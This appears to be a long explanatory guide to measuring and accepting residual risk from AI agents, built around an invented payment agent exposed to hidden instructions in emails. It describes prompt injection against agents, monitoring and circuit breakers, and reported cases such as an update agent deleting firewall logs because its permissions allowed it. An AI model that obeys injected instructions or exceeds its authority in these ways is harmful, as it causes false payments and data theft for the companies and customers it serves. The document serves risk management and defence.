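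| Cost of a theft of records | $1,800 | $61,200 |

The estimated loss depends most on the cost of a theft, and next on the probability that an attack succeeds. Months of extra attack tests would narrow only the estimate of that probability. An afternoon with a lawyer and the database manager would probably improve the loss estimate more, because they could work out how many customers the agent can look up and what the company would owe them.

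Changing the system would help even more. Moving customer records to a database that the agent can't open would cut the average loss from $33,000 to about $2,100. If the agent needs some of those records, a daily limit on how many it can open would work much like the payment cap.

### When rare losses are very large

Few simulated years have a loss close to the $33,000 average. In 98% of them the company loses $20,000 or less, and in most of the rest it loses far more than $33,000. A finance director who set aside $33,000 a year would have more than the company needed for decades, and then perhaps far too little to cover a large loss.

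The average is also sensitive to the assumed range of costs. The most expensive 5% of thefts, those above $10 million, account for about 40% of the expected loss from stolen records. If the company decides it was too sure of the cost and widens the range to between $33,000 and $30 million, with the same middle value, the average yearly loss triples to about $100,000. That increase comes entirely from a changed opinion about events that nobody at the company has seen.

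The number of runs also affects the accuracy of the estimate. In 10,000 simulated years, only about six have a loss above $10 million, so the average could easily be $8,000 too high or too low. A million runs would reduce that error to under $1,000 and take little computing time, but they would not correct a wrong range.

The choice of distribution can exclude extreme losses altogether. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies FAIR to the 2023 cyberattack on the casino company MGM Resorts, with 10,000 runs. The average yearly loss was $92.58 million, and only 5% of runs exceeded $122.03 million, about a third more than the average. The analysis used PERT distributions, which are popular because an expert only has to supply a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. The average is (a + 4m + b)/6, and no sampled value can exceed b. If a company entered $10 million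 as its highest cost, no run would include a $50 million theft.

The company should report both the average loss and the chance that the loss exceeds some large sum. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) lists this as one way to present a FAIR result. The most useful threshold is probably the loss that would put the company out of business.

### Losses that strike many companies at once

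Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. Their total loss averages $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, about 10 companies suffer a loss in a typical year, and the number exceeds 20 less than once in 500 years, so an insurer with $20 million in reserve could nearly always pay. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the only danger is an attack that works on every copy, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a combined $1 billion in the other.

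*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers whether the failure of a foundation model, a general model that many products depend on, meets the usual criteria for an insurable risk. Such failures are random enough to qualify, and customers don't cause them. But all the model's customers make claims at the same time, and a premium that covered the worst case would be more than they would pay. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) raises the same concern about office software, where a few suppliers serve most businesses.

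A shared failure doesn't change the payment company's own average loss, but it would make a bad year harder to survive, because the company would be competing with every other victim for investigators and lawyers, and its insurer might be short of money. Choosing a less common model helps only in part, because the same attack can work on several models. In the Gray Swan competition, one family of nearly identical messages worked on nine.

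### Red, amber and green

Many organisations skip these calculations and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green, amber or red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these grids mathematically and found that they can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a company calls a yearly likelihood between 1% and 10% "medium". It calls a loss below $100,000 "low", a loss from $100,000 to $1 million "medium", and anything larger "high".

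| Risk | Cell | Colour | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% chance of losing $90,000 | Medium, low | Green | $8,100 |
| 2% chance of losing $110,000 | Medium, medium | Amber | $2,200 |
| 2% chance of losing $1.1 million | Medium, high | Red | $22,000 |
| 9% chance of losing $50 million | Medium, high | Red | $4,500,000 |

The green risk is nearly four times as large as the amber one, and the two red risks differ by a factor of about 200. Cox calls the second problem range compression. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). When frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. The payment company's risks follow that pattern, since false payments are more likely than thefts of records and cost much less.

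The ratings are also subjective. The security team at the telecoms company Swisscom gave this as one reason for moving to FAIR, according to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*. The team could not say what "red" or "high" meant.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices. He acknowledges Cox's criticisms but says that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and prompts a discussion that can be more useful than the rating. Cox himself recommends using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind each rating. A matrix seems acceptable for a first sort of a long inventory, but it is a bad basis for dividing a budget because, as Cox shows, its colours don't contain the information needed to do that well.

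### Can attacks have probabilities?

A deeper objection, which applies to FAIR as much as to matrices, is that attackers adapt. They choose their targets, learn from failure and move to whatever the defenders have neglected, so last year's frequency of attacks may be a poor guide to next year's. Insurers can price house fires because fires don't adapt this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges much of this, noting that ransom payments can vary widely from year to year and that the ransomware group Cl0p went from encrypting and stealing its victims' data to mostly just stealing it.

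An estimate can be useful without being a forecast. It can show what follows if certain conditions hold, for instance that attacks stay below 120 a year and no attacker is more skilled than the testers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the damage stays flat, the model clearly needs revision, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute.

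Whether a rough range is good enough depends on the decision. Access to customer records adds about $31,000 a year to the payment company's average loss. If keeping the agent out of those records costs $5,000 a year in staff time, it is worth doing even if the estimate is three times too high. If it costs $25,000, the estimate is too rough to show whether it is worth doing. The objection still fully applies to anyone who quotes the $33,000 without the conditions, since one capable new attacker could make that figure worthless.

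### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When data are missing, estimates have to rely on guesses, and some ways of collecting guesses are better than others. Murray and colleagues (2025), whose lead author is at the research organisation SaferAI, made one of the most detailed attempts in AI security to collect such guesses. Their work covers criminals and governments who use AI to attack ordinary computer systems, but not attacks on AI agents, so the payment company can use the method but none of the figures.

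Murray and colleagues built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To succeed, an attack must complete a series of steps, such as getting into the network and then running malicious code. For each step, an expert estimates the chance of success given that the previous step succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the attack's overall chance of success without assuming that the steps are independent. A Bayesian network links the steps to scores on two tests of AI hacking ability, so the estimated risk changes as AI improves.

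The estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, came from nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached. For each input to the model, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made new estimates on their own. This is a version of the Delphi method, which aims to let people learn from each other without simply following the most forceful speaker. The model required 50 such estimates from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months.

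The simulation then drew all its inputs from one expert at a time. An expert who is pessimistic about the number of attackers may also be pessimistic about damage, and mixing inputs from different people would make the extremes cancel out.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that value. The average total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, a lopsided distribution like the one in the payment company's simulation.

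For the other eight risk models, a language model simulated five experts. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, possibly only because they were too alike. A company that asks a chatbot to estimate the cost of a data breach will probably get a figure that is too low and stated with too much confidence.

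Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare catastrophes account for much of the average, and that experts find such tails hard to judge by intuition. They suggest modelling the extreme cases separately. The payment company could do this by asking its lawyer separately about an ordinary theft of records and the worst theft the database makes possible.

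### What insurers cover in 2026

An insurance policy that covered losses from thefts of records up to $10 million would pay out about $24,000 a year on average and leave the company with about $9,000 in losses. Of that, about $7,000 comes from thefts above the limit and about $2,000 from false payments, which this policy doesn't cover. The premium would have to exceed $24,000 to cover the insurer's costs. These estimates assume that the policy has no deductible and that the insurer accepts the claim. The second assumption is doubtful in 2026.

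Most existing insurance policies were not written with AI in mind. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites the broker Aon's figure that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers are "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes them. The article describes the industry as divided over how to respond.

Some insurers are adding exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a part of Verisk that writes standard forms used by many US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes only coverage for personal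 and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content, including text or code, which covers practically every AI agent.

These forms would not affect a claim for a false payment, because general liability insurance covers harm to other people, not money stolen from the policyholder. But they show that the market is moving toward excluding AI risks, and Verisk is considering a further exclusion for agents. It is not clear how many insurers have adopted the first three, and Verisk's head of liability told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions.

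Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, Cowbell's policy is designed to address losses including misdirected transactions, exposed data and agents that exceed their authority, which are similar to those on the payment company's own list.

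Insurers often price such policies using simulated tests of how often the system makes errors, so they face the same problems with test results as the company does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing prices on records of what an agent actually does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) relies on exclusions and sub-limits, which are lower ceilings for particular kinds of loss, to limit the damage from a failure that hits many customers at once. A buyer should look for both, because a policy with a $10 million limit may pay much less when a fault in a widely used model causes the loss.

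Cover also depends on who suffers the loss. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the UK law firm Stewarts, finds that the victim of an attack by an autonomous agent may well be able to claim on an ordinary cyber policy, since these typically cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The business that operates the agent is in a weaker position, because its cyber policy doesn't automatically cover harm to others and its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the business itself. The payment company should ask its insurer, in writing, whether it would pay for a transfer that an agent proposed and an employee approved.

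### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1 is a security and safety standard for AI agents, linked to insurance. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in July 2025. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk and insurers can insist on certain precautions.

The standard has more than 50 safeguards in six areas, with quarterly third-party tests and annual recertification, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists some of the requirements. A company must limit an agent's data access to what its task requires, prevent personal data from leaking through outputs and logs, and run a programme of adversarial tests. The first requirement would have made the payment company reconsider the agent's access to customer records,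 the most valuable change in the calculation.

The arrangement has a conflict of interest. Zeltser, a security specialist, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any certified agent that failed. That gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, but a weaker one if other insurers carry most of the losses.

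Nobody yet knows how much certification reduces losses. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whose laboratory contributed to the AIUC-1 consortium's work, told Help Net Security that the standard is too new for a study comparing incident rates. Until one exists, certification alone gives the payment company no basis for lowering its success probability. The company can ask the supplier for the quarterly test results and use them if they cover the version it runs.

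## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Someone has to compare the bound on expected loss with the most the payment company is willing to risk, then decide whether to run or stop the agent and take responsibility for that decision.

### The decision step by step

The company should set its threshold before seeing any test results, because a threshold chosen afterwards tends to be just above whatever risk the tests showed. The threshold also needs a confidence level. For example, the board might require an expected loss of at most $10,000 a year, shown at 95% confidence, and a less than 0.1% chance of losing more than $1 million in a year.

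With access to customer records, the agent fails both requirements. Its average loss is $33,000 a year, and the chance of losing more than $1 million is 0.6%. The company has four options:

- reduce the risk, by adding controls or giving the agent less to do
- transfer part of it to an insurer
- avoid it, by not using an agent for this task
- accept it

The company should start by moving the customer records out of the agent's reach, and do so before the attack tests so that it doesn't have to repeat them. Suppose the changed agent then passes 600 tests, and false payments of at most $20,000 each are the only loss left in the calculation.

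The earlier limits of 90 attacks a year and a 0.5% success probability give a bound of $9,000, which seems to pass but may hold with as little as 85% confidence. This is because it combines separate 95% limits on the share of attacks the company detects, the number of attacks, and the success probability. For 95% confidence overall, each of the three limits needs about 98.3% confidence, which raises the bound to about $13,700. Another 240 clean tests, which would take five weeks at ten a day, would lower it to about $9,800.

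The company can now accept the remaining risk if the agent is worth more to it than the expected loss and running costs combined. Whoever accepts the risk needs the authority to switch the agent off. The head of payments owns the inventory entry but also wants the agent to succeed, so the finance director, whose budget would bear the loss, is a better choice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk accepted | False payments caused by hostile emails |
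| Bound | $9,800 a year at 95% confidence, from 840 clean tests |
| Threshold | $10,000 a year, set by the board before the tests |
| Assumptions | No attacker is more skilled than the testers; the payment cap is on; the agent can't open customer records |
| Left out | Harm the agent does without an attack, which has its own entry |
| Accepted by | The finance director |
| Expires | After six months |
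| Reopen early if | The model, tools or filter change; a hostile email leads to a proposed payment, even one the approver rejects; staff confirm ten or more attacks in a month; somebody publishes an attack that works on this model |

When the acceptance expires, the agent stops unless the finance director renews it. Without an expiry date, the decision would stay in force by default long after the evidence was out of date.

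The trigger of ten attacks in a month is based on the logs. Staff now confirm about four attacks a month, and at that average, chance alone would produce a month with ten or more only about once in ten years. If the average doubled, attacks would usually reach the trigger within a few months.

According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to confirm the problem.

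In 2026, OpenAI reconsidered whether the remaining risk from one of its models was acceptable. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited use by staff, in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

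### The US federal model

US federal agencies have a formal version of this procedure. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually called SP 800-37, covers the life of a computer system from the choice of controls to continuous monitoring. Government policy requires agencies to follow it, and companies may also use it.

Before a system goes into operation, a senior manager called the authorising official decides whether its risk is acceptable. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the purpose of this step is accountability. The official receives a package containing a summary, the security and privacy plan, the assessors' reports, and a plan of action and milestones. The official can then authorise the system or refuse. Staff may prepare the decision, but only the official can accept the risk.

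The plan of action and milestones lists the weaknesses that the agency intends to fix, with the resources needed and a completion date for each. According to NIST's FAQ, since the 2018 revision staff have drawn up this plan while they assess the controls, one step before the official decides. If the official accepts a weakness instead of having it fixed, the weakness stays in the assessment report and staff monitor the risk for changes.

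An authorisation can lapse on a fixed date or continue for as long as monitoring supports it. NIST presents continuous monitoring as a way to keep an authorisation valid while threats and technology change. Keeping an authorisation valid is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, because every model update requires new attack tests.

### Entries without a fix date

A plan of action suits a flaw that someone can fix. For example, the payment company might find that its agent takes instructions from any employee, a flaw NVIDIA's red team often found. The entry for that flaw would differ from the entry for hidden instructions.

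| | Agent obeys any employee | Instructions hidden in emails |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Restrict who can instruct the agent | Limit the harm and keep testing |
| Date | Repair finished by 31 March | No repair date; next review on 31 March |
| Evidence | A test shows that the restriction works | The current bound on the expected loss |
| Entry closes when | The test passes | A defence holds up against adaptive attackers, or the company stops using the agent for this task |

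If the company set a repair date for prompt injection, it would have to postpone it repeatedly, and staff would get used to overdue entries, including those for flaws they could have fixed. It is better for the plan to list work that can be finished, such as requiring a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details, and for the acceptance record to cover the risk that remains after that work.

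On the review date, the reviewer checks whether a repairable flaw has been fixed, but for an unsolved problem the reviewer considers whether the company should still be running the agent, given newer attacks, newer defences and the latest logs.

### What the cyber agencies tell deployers

In their joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether the work needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. They offer no formula for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

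The agencies recommend that organisations that go ahead have written policies defining who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The agent's access and independence should start small and grow in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce them. The organisation should classify the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

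One of the agencies' scenarios shows why permissions matter as much as approvals. An agent that installs software updates has broad access to a company's files. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

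The guidance doesn't give a figure for "low-risk". If the payment company counted any risk below its own threshold as low, the advice would be meaningless. If the company lets an agent handle payments despite the advice, it should record the reason and follow the phased approach. For example, the agent could spend the first three months drafting proposals that staff compare with their own work. It could then propose payments to accounts that have not changed for a year, and only later payments to new accounts. Each extension would change the risk, so the company would need to decide again whether to accept it.

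### The EU's legal test

Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need. They must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined beforehand.

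The article gives no figure for acceptable risk. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so money stolen from the company that runs the system would not normally count. The payment agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, but the recruiter's CV-scoring model probably is, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

Article 9 is hard to apply to unsolved problems because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It still seems to cover prompt injection, because permission limits reduce the harm even though they leave the cause in place. A provider might argue that prompt injection is excluded because it has no fix, but that argument looks weak when the harm can be reduced.

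These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review, the Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July. It moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, and many follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet them. The code has its own acceptance step for "systemic" risks, meaning very large harms such as help with biological weapons. The developer defines measurable tiers for each risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. It should continue developing or selling the model only if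 it judges the risk acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet its duties under the EU Act and a similar Californian law. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a second-hand account, reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The same sorts of event reopen the payment company's decision, although the harms OpenAI must consider are far larger than a false payment.

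### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for developing powerful models. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the models Anthropic has deployed (Anthropic, 2026). The first report covers a small number of catastrophic risks, taking into account both what the models can do and the measures that limit the danger. It therefore describes residual risk, but the payment company's losses would be too small to appear in it. The payment company will learn more about its own problem from the attack success rates in a system card.

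One section of the first report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR, an outside reviewer, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material from Anthropic, that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk could still have been very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and promised a further review if the changes affected its opinions.

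Reviews like this are not yet routine. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewers. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a leading model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety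 cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be hard.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigations when a model misbehaves. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, lists audits, written dissents about how a run might go wrong, a check that the list of residual risks is complete, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The three approvals resemble the federal model with three authorising officials, but here all three are senior managers at the company that wants the model. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, a problem shared by any inventory.

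The proposal doesn't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. For deployment, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI can release a model with "High" capability once its risks are "sufficiently minimized", which leaves much more to judgement than a $10,000 limit.

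Safety cases also need adapting for agents under attack. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers usually argue that a system is safe when people use it as intended, under stated conditions, but many of an agent's risks come from people who misuse it. A safety case for the payment agent would have to state which attackers it covers, as the bounds for a stated level of attacker effort do. Long also warns against drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. If the payment company left its human approver outside the boundary, nobody would have to show that the approver notices false payments.

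### What outside reviewers could check

An outside reviewer can't prove that a list of risks is complete or that no better attack exists. But much of a developer's argument, or a payment company's, rests on records that somebody else could examine:

- whether the threshold has an earlier date than the test results
- whether the tests used the version now in service, with the same controls
- whether the report counts every set of tests, including the bad ones
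- whether a sample of the attacks gives the same results when the reviewer runs it again
- whether the logs contain incidents that the report omits
- whether anyone objected to the decision, and how the managers replied

The last two depend on access to material that companies rarely publish. OpenAI's guidelines would help with the logs, since they recommend storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. A reviewer whom the company chooses and pays may still hesitate to criticise it, so a right to publish the findings is worth asking for.

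### When the risk falls on someone else

The finance director accepts a risk that other people partly bear. If a thief takes customer records, the customers may suffer fraud, and the company pays only what courts, regulators and contracts make it pay. In the earlier simulation, stolen records cost the company an average of $31,000 a year. If a theft costs everyone, including the company, three times what it costs the company alone, the average total loss is $93,000 a year. A company that counts only its own losses could accept a risk that it would reject if it had to pay for everyone's.

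The imbalance is larger for frontier developers. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI should run the tests that led to the breach of its servers. In the same post about Astra 6.1, thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI treats training as something that must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a company should start by guaranteeing that it will not interfere with other businesses, and train only if it can keep that guarantee.

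Compensation partly addresses the objection. Thezvi would accept some damage if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI did pay, but says that unbounded damage is very different. The payment company can come close to meeting his condition because its cap limits each theft and it can promise in its contracts to cover suppliers' losses. Compensation works less well for harms that money can't repair, such as the release of someone's home address to a violent former partner.

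The company can also count other people's losses in full when it compares the risk with its threshold, and tell those people what risk it has accepted on their behalf. An outside auditor can check whether it did either. But the people at risk have no right to refuse unless a law or a contract gives them one.

### When the threshold moves

The payment company could have avoided five weeks of tests by raising its threshold from $10,000 to $14,000. It could also have reported the $9,000 bound without mentioning the lower confidence. Anyone who sets a threshold for their own product faces similar temptations, including developers whose safety policies set thresholds for their own models.

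In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy lengthened the interval to six months because, it said, rushing makes tests worse. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi makes the more serious criticism that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

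Some changes are justified, because a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Publishing the changes helps outsiders judge which ones are. Anthropic keeps its old versions online and marks the changes in many of the newer ones, so critics can object to particular changes. A stricter rule would require reporting each result against both the old and new thresholds, and using the new one only for later decisions. The payment company could adopt that rule with almost no extra work.

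A published threshold is of limited use if outsiders can't check the measurement. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Its chief scientist acknowledges that such values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the improvement a model gains by reasoning in steps.

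Thresholds set by law would be harder for a developer to adjust. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. OpenAI has a commercial interest in common rules, because they would stop less careful rivals from gaining an advantage, but that is no reason to reject them. How much such a law would limit a developer's freedom to set its own thresholds depends on how precise the law is. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but leaves the provider to judge, at least at first, what is acceptable.

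## Ranking unsolved problems for research

The payment company has accepted a risk of up to $9,800 a year because no known defence removes it. Research might produce such a defence, but a funder that pays for work on hidden instructions has less left for other unsolved problems, so it needs to rank the problems in the inventory by how much good its money would do. The largest risk may not come first, because extra money may barely improve the chance of solving it.

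### From an inventory to a ranking

For each problem, the funder estimates how much yearly loss a solution would remove (R), the cost of the grant (C), and the chance of finding a solution without the grant (q₀) and with it (q₁). Then:

**expected yearly benefit per dollar = R × (q₁ − q₀)/C**

Existing funding affects both chances. If a field already receives $200 million a year, its most promising ideas are probably funded, and another $10 million may barely change the chance of success. The same grant could double the work in a neglected field.

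R should be the loss that remains with today's controls in place. If every company capped its agents' payments, a defence against hidden instructions would prevent less loss. R should also be a best estimate, not an upper bound, because a bound is highest where people have tested least. The payment company's bound on the success probability was 14% after 20 clean tests and 0.5% after 600. A funder that ranked problems by their bounds could rate one problem 28 times as serious as another only because people had tested it less.

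In this invented example, the losses are yearly totals for all companies that use agents.

| Problem | Yearly loss | Loss a solution would remove | Others' yearly spending | Grant | Chance of a solution without and with the grant | Expected yearly benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | $1,000m | $600m | $200m | $10m | 20%, 21% | $6m | $0.60 |
| Undoing harmful actions | $300m | $90m | $20m | $20m | 20%, 30% | $9m | $0.45 |
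| Poisoned memory | $200m | $100m | $5m | $10m | 10%, 30% | $20m | $2.00 |

A grant for research on poisoned memory does more than three times as much good as one for research on hidden instructions, even though hidden instructions cause five times as much loss. Research on undoing harmful actions has a larger expected benefit than research on hidden instructions, but it ranks lower because it costs twice as much.

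The ranking applies only to the next grant. After memory research receives its first $10 million, a second $10 million might raise the chance of a solution only from 30% to 35%. The second grant would then be worth $0.50 per dollar spent, and research on hidden instructions would become the better investment.

The estimated change in the chance of success is the least reliable number in the table. If the grant raised the chance of solving the problem of hidden instructions by four percentage points instead of one, that research would be worth $2.40 per dollar and would rank first. Nobody can measure the difference between one point and four in advance. The ranking also depends on how long a solution lasts. A memory defence that attackers defeat after two years would return $4 per dollar in total, while a way of separating instructions from data that worked for 20 years would return $12.

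The problems also overlap. A model that reliably separated instructions from data might also resist poisoned notes, which would make a separate memory defence unnecessary. If there is a 20% chance of that happening without the memory grant, the grant's expected benefit falls from $20 million to $16 million. The grant still ranks first here, but in a long list such overlaps could change the order.

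### The 2025 expert survey

Funders rarely have figures like those in the example, so they often ask experts. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The lead author works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area, and 53 of them (about one in ten) responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

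Respondents chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional, targeted funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

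O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25 that they call "promise". They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement, including every area under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. The table shows the top-ranked of the remaining 76 areas and those closest to agent security.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
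|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 8 | Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 7 and 6 |
| 20 | Evaluating the safety of agents' tools | 4.11 | 3.89 | 15.99 | 9 |
| 41 | Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 7 and 6 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
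| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |

Monitoring means automated tools that track what agents do. Its nine raters agreed with one another more than raters did in most areas. Some respondents thought it would benefit strongly from more money but worried about its overlap with surveillance, so they wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control.

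Nine of the 15 most promising areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm rather than removing its cause. Respondents were also generally optimistic. All but one of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both statements.

Prompt injection's rank of 51st is surprising, since the organisations that replied to NIST a year later agreed that it was the top threat to agents. One likely reason for the low rank is that the survey defined importance by the risk of a single large disaster. Prompt injection could cost thousands of companies $200,000 each without causing a disaster of the size the survey asked about. Its rank is therefore not a good reason for a funder that cares about ordinary business losses to ignore it.

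### Important areas that need more than $10 million

In the survey, access control had the largest gap between importance and tractability, followed by supply-chain integrity. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes for this kind of security work, lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million. They suggest governments are well placed to fund them.

The access-control item is less relevant to agents than its name suggests. It mainly covers who can access a model's weights and how to prevent their theft. It also includes better authentication and strict checks on inputs and outputs, which would help with agents, but its rating doesn't cover research on what an agent should be allowed to do. The supply-chain item is closer to the problem of malicious tools because it includes automatic checks on the origin and integrity of outside code.

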